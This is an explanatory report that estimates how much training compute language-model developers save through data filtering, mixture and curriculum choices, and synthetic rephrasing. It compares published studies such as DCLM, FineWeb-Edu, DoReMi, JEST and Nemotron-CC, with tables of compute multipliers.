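The bread recipe is now clean, in English and free of duplicates. The last step is to decide whether it is good enough to keep. The developer trains a quality classifier to distinguish documents they want more of (the positives) from ordinary web pages (the negatives), then keeps the pages that score above a threshold.

Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples. The best one used fastText, a small program that scores a page from its individual words and pairs of neighbouring words, without assessing whether the page makes sense. In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each word contributes to the score. Among ordinary words, "Why" (+672) and "Answer:" (+620) raise it the most, while "Comment" (−466) and "Posted" (−450) lower it. A page that explains why dough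 rises would probably score higher than a bare recipe followed by reader comments.

These preferences come from the positive examples. Li and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations as positive examples. They compared this choice with more traditional ones, for each choice keeping the top 10 percent of pages and training a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

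| Positive examples | Core score |
|---|---|
| Instructions and simple explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

The last two scores are below the 36.9 that RefinedWeb achieved without any classifier, so a classifier trained on the wrong examples can be worse than none. The threshold matters less. Keeping the top 15 percent instead of the top 10 lowered the score from 41.0 to 39.8, and keeping the top 20 lowered it to 38.7. Changing details of the classifier moved MMLU accuracy from 35 to 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens.

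Li and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways to score pages. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the fastText classifier raised the core score from 27.5 to 30.2. The score was 28.6 when they asked a language model whether each page was helpful, 29.0 when they kept the pages that a small language model predicted most accurately, and 26.1 when they kept the pages that other sites were most likely to link to. Human judgments of quality were of only limited value for finding good training text, which fits the results for Wikipedia.

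The classifier's 2.7-point gain converts to a compute saving of about 1.9×. The curves that Mizrahi and colleagues measured imply a saving of about 2.6× for the same filter on a different set of benchmarks. The two estimates agree fairly well, given how rough the conversion is.

### The comparison with Llama

The best-known result from DCLM is larger. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of their filtered web text, with some code and mathematics added. It scored 64 percent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent and took 6.6 times as much training compute. This comparison does not establish that the better corpus alone reduces compute by a factor of 6.6.

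Llama 3 still scored two points higher, and gaining two points can take a lot of compute in runs of this size. The model recipes also differed. Towards the end of training, Li and colleagues switched to a more strictly filtered mixture with 30 percent mathematics. They did this in two separate runs and averaged the resulting parameters. Meta has not published the Llama 3 corpus, so outsiders cannot train both models the same way and see how much of the difference remains.

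The biggest distortion comes from overtraining, which means training a small model on far more tokens than the most efficient split would use. Developers do this because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, when about 20 would make the best use of training compute. The DCLM model had about 380. The loss formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues implies that an efficient run could match the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, instead of the 7.2 × 10²³ that Meta used. The same correction reduces the DCLM run from 1.1 × 10²³ to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the ratio between the two runs falls from 6.6 to about 2.6. The exact figure is unreliable because the formula's constants come from another corpus, but much of the apparent saving comes from Meta's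 choice to train a small model on so many tokens.

A model trained on 280 billion DCLM tokens can also be compared with the older Llama 2 7B, which is the same size but used seven times the compute. The DCLM model scored 51 percent on MMLU, and Llama 2 scored 46 percent. The two were almost level on the core benchmarks, but Llama 2 had the higher average across all 53 benchmarks, at 34.1 against 31.8. So even here the sevenfold saving depends on the choice of benchmarks.

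### Filters since DataComp-LM

FineWeb-Edu came out in the same month as DCLM but filters for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, with an emphasis on school-level knowledge. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Running the classifier took 6,000 chip-hours, compared with 3,700 for a mid-sized DCLM training run, but the filtered data can be reused for any number of later models.

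A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The same model needed 300 billion tokens of Matrix, another public corpus, to reach a similar score. Penedo and colleagues describe this as almost ten times fewer tokens, but the figures give about 8×. Because the model size is the same, the saving in compute is also about 8×. This estimate is for one benchmark, at a score not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and against a corpus that differs in every processing step.

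The saving disappears on other tests. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared FineWeb-Edu with plain FineWeb by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 9.4 points higher on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and 3.0 points higher on MMLU. It scored 2.8 points lower on everyday common-sense questions and 1.2 points lower on PIQA, the test about physical tasks, so the multiplier for those two would be below 1.

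PreSelect, the method in *Predictive Data Selection*, uses model losses to choose examples of good data instead of choosing them by hand. Shum and colleagues assumed that a document is useful for training if models that do better on benchmarks also predict it better. They measured the loss of six Llama models, whose benchmark ranking was known, on 900,000 documents. A document's score is the fraction of the 15 possible model pairs in which the better model has the lower loss. They then trained a fastText classifier, using the roughly 200,000 documents with the highest scores as positives and a similar number with the lowest scores as negatives.

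They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on text from the same pool of 300 billion tokens, which had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated.

| Selection method | Training tokens | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 billion | 28.1 |
| Random (the whole pool) | 300 billion | 31.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 30 billion | 31.1 |
| DCLM classifier | 30 billion | 31.2 |
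| DCLM classifier | 90 billion | 32.6 |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 33.4 |

A model trained on the data PreSelect chose beat one trained on the whole pool with a tenth of the tokens, and Shum and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in compute. By the same reasoning, the two older classifiers also save nearly 10×, since they almost match the whole pool. Most of that figure therefore reflects an inefficient baseline, because a model with 1 billion parameters is too small to make good use of 300 billion tokens. By the refitted loss formula, a model about three times as large could reach the same loss on 57 billion tokens with a little over half the compute. Against that baseline, PreSelect would save about 5.5×. The saving at an equal score would be somewhat higher, because PreSelect scored two points more than the original baseline.

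Shum and colleagues report a 3× compute saving over the DCLM classifier, because a model trained on 30 billion tokens selected by PreSelect did better than one trained on 90 billion selected by DCLM. But to get 90 billion tokens from the same pool, they had to keep the top 30 percent of pages instead of the top 10, so the DCLM model trained longer on worse text. PreSelect still did better in a larger test with 3-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens for each method, scoring 39.5 to DCLM's 37.8.

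Ultra-FineWeb mainly saves compute for the researchers who design filters. Testing a corpus by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 chip-hours. Wang and colleagues instead continue training a nearly finished model for 10 billion tokens, with the candidate text as 30 percent of the mixture. This takes 110 chip-hours, and in a check on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu it gave similar trends to full training. They used this method to test candidate sets of positive examples, then trained a fastText classifier on the sets that helped. The resulting corpus averaged 45.9 percent on nine English benchmarks, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for FineWeb. They do not convert the gain into training compute. A second round of training the classifier on its own selections improved the results, but a third did not.

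The gains were smaller in a separate test. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) applied the older classifiers to FineWeb and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each selection. The FineWeb-Edu filter improved results by 1.4 percent and the DCLM filter by 2.0 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter model of a different design, the gains were 0.5 and 1.5 percent, respectively.

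By 2026 researchers were measuring new filters against DCLM's, a much stronger baseline than raw web pages, and the multipliers became smaller. *FLUX* (2026) presents a full cleaning process that keeps 50 billion usable tokens from a crawl where DCLM's keeps 40 billion. A model trained on 39 billion of the FLUX tokens used 34.4 percent less compute to match the overall score of a model trained on DCLM's data, a multiplier of about 1.5×. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses the activity inside a small language model to find text suited to chosen tasks. Averaged over six benchmarks, other selection methods needed 1.27 to 2.42 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Because the method selects text for particular tasks, the saving may not carry over to others.

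The most carefully measured of the new filters is the one for Beam. Reflection AI wrote detailed instructions for a strong language model, had it label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and trained a small classifier on the labels. To test it, the company trained models of increasing size with each classifier. It fitted a curve to the loss of the baseline models,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

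where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants. If a new model reaches loss L with compute C, its compute multiplier is

((L − c)/a)^(1/b) / C.

Reflection AI's classifier was 1.35× as compute-efficient as DCLM's on general web text, averaged across the model sizes. Reflection AI treats ratios within 5 percent of 1 as noise. Both classifiers ranked the same pages, and the best pages were repeated equally often, so the difference comes from the ranking alone. In a second experiment that changed only the repetition, repeating the best pages up to about twice, instead of using all the selected pages equally, saved roughly another 10 percent.

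There are still two reasons to be cautious about the multiplier. It is based on loss rather than benchmark scores, and Reflection AI chose the web text on which it measured that loss, which may favour its own filter. Unlike Li and colleagues, the company also found that judgments of quality were a useful guide to compute savings. In its tests, the classifier that agreed best with the labels and a set of hand-picked pages also saved the most compute, though the company acknowledges that agreement with human judgment need not predict savings.

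Removing exact copies left Beam with 101 trillion tokens of English web pages. Removing near-copies cut that to 47 trillion, rule-based filters to 15 trillion, and the classifier to 6.7 trillion. Strict filtering suits developers who have more text than they have the compute to train on. Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough compute, it would be best not to filter at all.

### The savings by step

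The table compares the estimates. "Curves" means that researchers trained models at several compute budgets and compared the fitted curves. "Inferred" means that the multiplier comes from a difference in points or from a few individual runs. Multiplying the rows together would give far too large a total, because the baselines differ and the gains overlap. The multipliers from curves are all below 3×, while the largest inferred ones come from small models, weak baselines or both.

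| Step or filter | Baseline | Model size and measure | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction with resiliparse | Common Crawl's own text | 1.4 billion, core score | about 2.3× | Inferred from points |
| Bloom filter | MinHash | 6.9 billion, core score | about 1× | Inferred from points |
| DCLM classifier | Same pages, no classifier | 1.4 billion, core score | about 1.9× | Inferred from points |
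| DCLM classifier | Unfiltered pages | Several sizes, ten benchmarks | about 2.6× | Curves (ratio of two multipliers from Mizrahi and colleagues) |
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix corpus | 1.7 billion, MMLU | about 8× | Inferred from token counts |
| PreSelect | Random selection | 1 billion, seven tasks | about 10× | Inferred from final scores |
| PreSelect | DCLM classifier | 1 billion, seven tasks | about 3× | Inferred from final scores |
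| Ultra-FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | 1.2 billion, nine benchmarks | none (gain of 1.3 points) | Points only |
| FLUX | DCLM | Overall benchmark score | about 1.5× | Inferred from compute at equal score |
| Neuron-activated graph | Several selection methods | Six benchmarks | 1.27–2.42× | Compute at equal accuracy |
| Beam classifier | DCLM classifier | Several sizes, loss on web text | 1.35× | Curves |
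| Beam's repetition of the best pages | Equal use of selected pages | Several sizes, loss | about 1.1× | Curves |

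## Does it help to choose the mixture and order of the data?

After filtering, a developer has several collections of clean text, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. The developer must then decide what share of training each source gets, when each one appears, and which examples go into each batch (the group of examples used for one update of the parameters). Good choices reduce the compute needed for training, but it also takes compute to find them.

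### Setting the shares with small models

Developers used to set each source's share of the training data by judgment. The Pile, a public corpus from 2020 with 22 sources, was about 11 percent general web pages from a collection called Pile-CC and about 11 percent medical papers from PubMed Central. Testing many mixtures on a full-size model would take too much compute. Most automatic methods therefore use proxy models, which are much smaller models that resemble the main one, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026).

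Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) introduced DoReMi, the best-known early method. They first train a small reference model on the default shares of each source, then train a proxy of the same size while repeatedly comparing the two models' losses on each one. The excess loss is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's. It is large for text that a small model can learn but the proxy has not learned yet, and small for easy text, which both models predict well, and for noise, which neither can predict.

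At each step, the program multiplies a source's share by e raised to its excess loss, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100 percent. Suppose two sources have equal shares and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.05. The multipliers are 1.35 and 1.05, so the shares become 56 and 44 percent. The final mixture is the average of the shares over the whole proxy run.

With models of 280 million parameters, this raised Pile-CC to 61 percent of the mixture and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. Xie and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the new mixture. After 75,000 steps, it reached the benchmark accuracy that the default mixture gave after 200,000, which they report as a 2.6× saving. The search used 8 percent as much compute as the main run, equivalent to another 16,000 steps. Including the search, the saving is 200,000 / (75,000 + 16,000), or about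 2.2×.

The gain was smaller on a corpus with only eight sources. The first round of DoReMi did about as well as giving each source an equal share, and DoReMi needed a second round to match a mixture that other developers had tuned on the benchmarks.

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced the single proxy run with 512 runs of 1-million-parameter models, each trained on a different random mixture of 17 sources from The Pile. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a model's loss on Pile-CC from its mixture. The regression can rate a million untested mixtures in seconds, and they averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. The search took about 2 percent of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens.

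At that size, the RegMix mixture averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks, against 45.1 for The Pile's default mixture. DoReMi's published shares, adjusted to the 17 available sources, scored 46.8, and so did a model trained only on Pile-CC, which consists of general web pages. Using Pile-CC alone therefore gave about three quarters of RegMix's gain without any search for a mixture. DoReMi also moved most of the weight to Pile-CC, so much of its saving may come from replacing poor default shares.

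*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built for its open model Olmo 3. This method also uses many proxy runs and a regression, but it predicts each benchmark task separately and limits how often the mixture can repeat a small source. In the paper's test, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the optimized mixture needed about a third as many steps as one that used each source in proportion to its size, a saving of 3.05×. Proportional shares are an easy baseline to beat because they don't favour useful text.

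### When small models pick the wrong mixture

These methods assume that the best mixture for a small model is also good for a large one. Liu and colleagues fitted a regression to results from 1-million-parameter models, and its ranking of mixtures had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking for 1-billion-parameter models. Chen and colleagues got a correlation of only 0.73 from 1-million-parameter models, and more than 0.89 from models with at least 15 million parameters.

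The two results may differ because Liu and colleagues predicted loss on web text, while Chen and colleagues predicted performance on 52 tasks that included maths and code. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) also found that small proxy models ranked mixtures well by loss on one web source, but that their accuracy depended on which loss was used. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) attributes the errors on maths and code to tiny models not being trained enough.

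Repetition is another cause of bad predictions. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Repetition Mismatch* by mixing web pages with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens. If WikiText makes up 10 percent of a main run of 8 billion tokens, the model goes through it almost seven times. In a trial run of 500 million tokens, the same share covers less than half of WikiText. A large share of WikiText therefore looks attractive in the trial, which doesn't show the harm from heavy repetition.

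They address this by shrinking the sources along with the run. A trial with a sixteenth of the tokens uses only a sixteenth of WikiText, so the number of repetitions stays the same. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the estimate of the best share from an ordinary trial of this length was off by 85 percentage points, compared with 10 points when the WikiText sample was also shrunk. But for a model with 30 million parameters, a single adjusted trial was less accurate than an ordinary one. Zhou and colleagues also judged mixtures only by loss on the high-quality text, so their best shares may not be best for general ability.

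The best mixture can also change with the size of the model. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge-rich text rose as models grew, while the shares of maths and code fell. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, at 700 million parameters, a mixture adjusted for that size beat the best mixture for a 200-million-parameter model. But the change is not always large. *Domain2Vec* (2025) found that mixtures of two sources ranked nearly the same at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one when used for a 16-billion-parameter model. A proxy half the size of the main model is much more reliable than one a thousandth the size, but it takes far more compute.

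### The best text in the last phase

Many developers now use a different mixture near the end of pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage, called mid-training or annealing, as further training on a smaller, better mixture while the learning rate falls. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Large adjustments let the model learn quickly but keep its parameters fluctuating, and smaller ones let them settle. Good text near the end may also help because less training follows that could overwrite what the model learned from it.

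*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the second generation of OLMo models, says the late mixture significantly improved results on many benchmarks. The developers made versions with 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. A maths collection of 10.7 billion tokens makes up about a fifth of the smallest version, and they used it twice in the middle version and four times in the largest. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next generation, describes a late mixture of 100 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 2.2 trillion, including synthetic maths problems and examples of following instructions.

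Loss drops quickly when the learning rate falls, even if the mixture stays the same, so a model's improvement during this phase can't all be credited to the better text. Maths problems and instructions also resemble some benchmark questions, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. A fair test keeps the learning-rate schedule fixed and changes only the late text.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two learning-rate schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated text in the last 10 percent of training. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually through most of the run. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Adding curated text raised the score with WSD to 38.10, the best of the four runs, but slightly lowered it with cosine. The model's developers suspect that the cosine schedule's learning rate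 was already too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

### Sorting documents from worst to best

A curriculum takes the idea further by sorting the documents themselves, so that their quality rises throughout training. Earlier studies had found little benefit from this. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. In simplified form, each training step changes the parameters by

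θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ,

where θₜ stands for the parameters at step t, ηₜ is the learning rate, and gₜ is the direction and strength of the change that the current batch calls for. In their standard setup, the learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001. A document at the very end would therefore move the parameters only 1/300 as far as it would have at the peak. Sorting puts the best documents where they have the least effect.

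Luo and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, sorted by the DCLM quality classifier. With a constant learning rate, the sorted text gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality held-out text than the same text in random order. With a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the advantage disappeared. The average benchmark score was 50.3 with sorting and 50.6 without, a difference too small to show that sorting did harm.

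They recovered the benefit either by lowering the learning rate only to about a third of its peak, or by keeping it constant and averaging the parameters of the last six saved versions of the model. Averaging reduces noise without shrinking the adjustments. Combining averaging with a moderate fall in the learning rate raised the average score by 1.64 points over random order with standard decay. If the average normally rises by 5 to 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the gain is equivalent to using about 1.5 to 2.1 times as much compute. The experiments cover only one model size, and the researchers picked the best of several settings, which could exaggerate the gain a little.

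The best place for high-quality text may also be somewhat before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find it. The researchers measured a finished model's loss on every batch it had trained on. A low loss means the model retained that batch well. They then trained several models, each with the same high-quality text in a different tenth of the run. The text helped most at the point in training where these losses were lowest, which can be well before the end if the learning rate falls in sudden steps. For a learning rate that falls steadily to zero, *Straight to Zero* (2025) found the lowest loss slightly before the final phase of training.

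### Choosing examples during training

A fixed order cannot respond to what the model has already learned. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduces JEST, a method that chooses each batch during training. The models in the paper match images with captions and do not generate text, so the savings do not apply directly to language models.

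JEST uses a reference model trained on a small, carefully chosen set of images and captions. It scores new examples by their learnability:

learnability = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model.

This is the same idea as DoReMi's excess loss, applied to examples instead of whole sources. A photo with the wrong caption gives both models a high loss, and a very familiar photo gives both a low one, so neither photo scores well. A correctly captioned photo of a rare bird may score highly because the reference model can match it to its caption and the model in training cannot yet.

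How hard an example is also depends on the others in its batch. Matching a photo of a robin to its caption is harder if the other photos include small birds than if they show only trucks. JEST therefore fills a batch in 16 rounds and rescores the remaining candidates after each round. In one setting, it keeps 32,768 examples out of 163,840.

Evans and colleagues report that the full version of their method needs up to 13 times fewer training steps, but it uses extra compute to process many examples that it then rejects. Another version, Flexi-JEST, reduces this extra compute by scoring images at low resolution, and needs up to 10 times less compute in total. The table compares the main models with SigLIP, an earlier model trained without this data selection.

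| Model | Training examples | Compute per step | Total compute | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 100% | 100% | 1× |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 233% | 23% | 4.3× |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 110% | 11% | 9× |

Both new models scored slightly higher than SigLIP on average. But the compute totals leave out training the reference model. JEST++ also relies on stored reference scores. If the developer has to compute those scores during the run, each step takes four times the normal compute, and the saving falls to 2.5×. Part of the saving from Flexi-JEST++ comes from the model recipe, which processes half of each batch at low resolution. That alone cuts the compute for training on a batch by 36 percent.

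Language models have less to gain from choosing examples jointly, because their loss on a document does not depend on the other documents in the batch. Grouping similar documents therefore does not make each one harder to predict, as grouping a robin with other small birds makes it harder to pick out.

### When selection costs as much as it saves

The cost of selection can be included in the multiplier. Let C be the compute for training on all the data, S the compute for selection, and f the fraction of C still needed to reach the same result. The multiplier is then

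C / (S + fC).

If selection costs exactly as much as the training it avoids, the multiplier is 1.

Yin and Rush (2024) measured this trade-off for fine-tuning in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using about 96 million tokens of instructions and answers. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on all of it takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They compared four kinds of selection:

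- Word matching looks for examples that share words with the target task.
- Embedding turns texts into lists of numbers with a small model and looks for similar lists.
- Perplexity selection uses the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model on each example.
- Gradient selection estimates how training on an example would change that model's loss on the target task.

The table gives the multiplier each method would have if it could find a tenth of the data that works as well as the full dataset, using Yin and Rush's estimates of selection compute. The 70-billion-parameter column assumes that training takes ten times as much compute and that the 7-billion-parameter model still selects the data.

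| Method | Selection compute (FLOP) | Multiplier, 7 billion | Multiplier, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 1 × 10⁸ | 10× | 10× |
| Embedding | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 9.1× | 9.9× |
| Perplexity | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3× | 7.5× |
| Gradient | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 0.5× | 3.6× |

For the smaller model, gradient selection takes almost twice as much compute as training on everything, so it uses more compute than it saves, however good its choices are. Perplexity selection takes a third as much compute as full training, so if it lets the developer skip only a third of the training, it saves no compute overall and the multiplier is 1.

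Gradient selection gave the best results for a fixed amount of training. But when Yin and Rush counted all the compute, including selection, the methods that need less compute to select data usually did better at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The methods that need more did better only at 70 billion. From fitted curves, they estimate that for perplexity selection the model in training should be about 5 times as large as the model that selects the data, and for gradient selection about 10 times as large. With a 7-billion-parameter model, gradient selection beat the methods that need less compute only when Yin and Rush divided the compute for its reusable selection work among 20 target tasks.

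The compute used to search for a mixture also matters less when the final training run is larger. Chen and colleagues recommend three proxy runs for each source plus three more, so a new search over 64 sources takes 195 runs. If each run trains a 30-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, the search takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 18 percent of the compute for their 1-billion-parameter test model, and including it would lower the 3.05× saving to about 2×. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the same search would add about 0.3 percent.

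Using a larger proxy to choose the mixture can take more compute than it saves. When Xie and colleagues used proxies as large as the main model, at sizes from 280 million to 1 billion parameters, the average saving in training steps rose to 4×. But the search required two extra full-size runs, one for the reference model and one for the proxy. With the shortened main run, the total was 2.25 times the compute of training on the default mixture, a multiplier of about 0.4.

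## How much compute does synthetic data save?

Synthetic data adds new text, while filtering and mixing can only make better use of existing text. Some studies report that synthetic data cuts training compute by a factor of 5 to 10, but those figures exclude the compute used to generate it.

### Three ways to write training text

Researchers call the model that writes the text the generator. It can rephrase an existing page, write textbook-like text from a short prompt, or turn a document into questions and answers. The table shows invented examples about bread.

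| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "HOME > RECIPES > BREAD. Leave dough in fridge overnight!! cold slows the yeast = more flavour. Share this" | "Bread dough benefits from a night in the refrigerator. The cold slows the yeast, which gives the flavour more time to develop." |
| Textbook generation | "Write a chapter on fermentation for college students, with exercises." | "Yeast feeds on the sugars in dough and releases carbon dioxide and alcohol. Exercise 1: Explain why chilled dough rises more slowly." |
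| Questions and answers | The same bread page | "Question: Why should dough rest in the fridge? Answer: The cold slows the yeast, so more flavour develops." |

Textbook generation can introduce factual errors because the model has to supply the facts itself, whereas in rephrasing and question-writing the facts come from the source page.

Textbook generation became popular before rephrasing. In 2023 Microsoft trained its Phi models, which had fewer than 2 billion parameters, partly on synthetic textbooks. They outperformed models up to ten times their size, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, which sells data curation. The comparison doesn't give a compute multiplier because the models had different training recipes. Writing the textbooks also took a powerful generator. Rephrasing needs a much smaller one because the original page supplies the information, and by 2025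 it had become more common.

### Mixing rephrased and natural text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared all three kinds of text by training more than 1,000 models. They used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite unfiltered Common Crawl pages as either Wikipedia-style articles or lists of questions and answers. For the textbooks, Mistral made a ten-chapter outline from a page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, for readers ranging from schoolchildren to experts.

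Kang and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They measured the models' loss on held-out Wikipedia articles and on 14 kinds of English text from The Pile, including books, research papers and film subtitles. The table gives the results for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Training text | Compared with natural web text alone |
|---|---|
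| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds natural | Same loss with 5–10× fewer tokens, at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third natural | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds natural | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

The researchers used about 400 additional models to search for the best share of synthetic text. The best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was about 30 percent at every size they tried. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50 percent in small runs towards 30 percent in larger ones. For textbooks, it was under 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale. The 30 percent figure is rough because the search tried shares of 20 and 50 percent but nothing in between.

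The reason a mixture beats either source alone is not obvious. Kang and colleagues counted words and found that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web pages. Every corpus lacked some words that were common in the test text, and a model predicts such words badly, so combining sources helps to fill the gaps. But Common Crawl alone matched the test text's word frequencies most closely and still did not give the lowest loss, so vocabulary explains only part of the result.

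Two features of the experiment probably make the 5–10× saving look larger than most developers would get. First, the natural text was unfiltered, so the rewriting also removed menus and sales clutter that a quality filter could have removed. Second, the model size was fixed at 1 billion parameters. A model that size is already heavily overtrained after 100 billion tokens, so more text hardly helps it. By the refitted loss formula from the first section, going from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens lowers its loss by only about 0.09, so a corpus that lowered the loss by that much would count as a 5× saving. A developer who could also enlarge the model would get the same reduction from natural text with about 2.2 times the compute. A developer training on the mixture could also divide compute better between model size and tokens, so the fair figure is probably between 2.2× and 5×.

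### Which pages to rewrite, and how

Rewriting can clean up a bad page or present a good page in several new forms. Nvidia did both for its Nemotron-CC corpus (Su, Kong and colleagues, *Nemotron-CC*, 2024). The company scored Common Crawl pages with three quality classifiers and sorted them into five tiers. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote each page in the lowest tier in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors, turning 403 billion tokens into 336 billion.

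The top tier held 451 billion tokens of pages that were already well written. Here the aim was to get more distinct text out of them, because repeating the same pages many times helps less and less. The generator rewrote each page in up to five ways:

- as a Wikipedia-style article,
- as questions and answers of different kinds, which Su and colleagues appended to the original passage,
- as a shorter, clearer version,
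- as a passage that keeps only the knowledge in the page, and
- as an organised list of facts.

These versions totaled 1.5 trillion tokens. The generator tended to oversimplify long inputs, so Su and colleagues fed it each page in segments. They left the middle tiers unchanged because they lacked time and computing resources.

To test the rewrites, Su and colleagues trained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. In one pair, replacing low-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0, although MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suspect the generator introduced some false information, but did not check its facts. In the other pair, the baseline repeated the best pages eight times, and replacing four of those repetitions with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. They report no compute multiplier.

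In *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI trained models with 8 billion parameters on its own text. They needed 23.2 billion tokens to match models trained on 180 billion tokens of the lightly cleaned RedPajama corpus, a saving of 7.7×. Matching models trained on the same amount of a mixture containing Nvidia's best synthetic text took 66.2 billion tokens, a saving of 2.7×.

The larger figure combines filtering with rewriting, because DatologyAI rewrote a high-quality selection of pages from DataComp-LM. The company's tests roughly indicate how much the rewriting added. After 180 billion tokens, the model trained on RedPajama averaged 56.6 percent on 14 benchmarks, and the one trained on BeyondWeb averaged 63.7 percent. When the company replaced 40 percent of the RedPajama text with questions and answers made from RedPajama pages, the average was 58.4 percent. So a simple form of rewriting, without better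 source pages, gave about a quarter of BeyondWeb's gain over RedPajama.

The company also ran smaller experiments, in which each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Half of the tokens came from the same good web pages for every model, and only the other half changed.

| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same good pages again | 45.5% |
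| Low-quality web pages | 45.6% |
| Plain summaries of the good pages | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia, a public corpus of synthetic textbooks and stories | 47.1% |
| Rewritten low-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Rewritten good pages | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Plain summaries did almost as well as Cosmopedia, even though a larger generator wrote Cosmopedia from a planned set of topics. Much of the benefit of synthetic textbooks may therefore come from packing information into fewer words. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these results and does not publish its full method, so outsiders cannot repeat the best run.

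The open study *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the format of the rewrites more directly. Its models had 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten. The same model trained on the filtered DataComp-LM corpus scored an average of 13.8 across 12 benchmarks. Rewriting pages as maths problems with solutions raised the average to 15.3, tables with a question raised it to 14.8, and lists of frequently asked questions raised it to 14.5. Wikipedia-style rewriting lowered it to 13.1, so it saved no compute compared with training on a well-filtered corpus.

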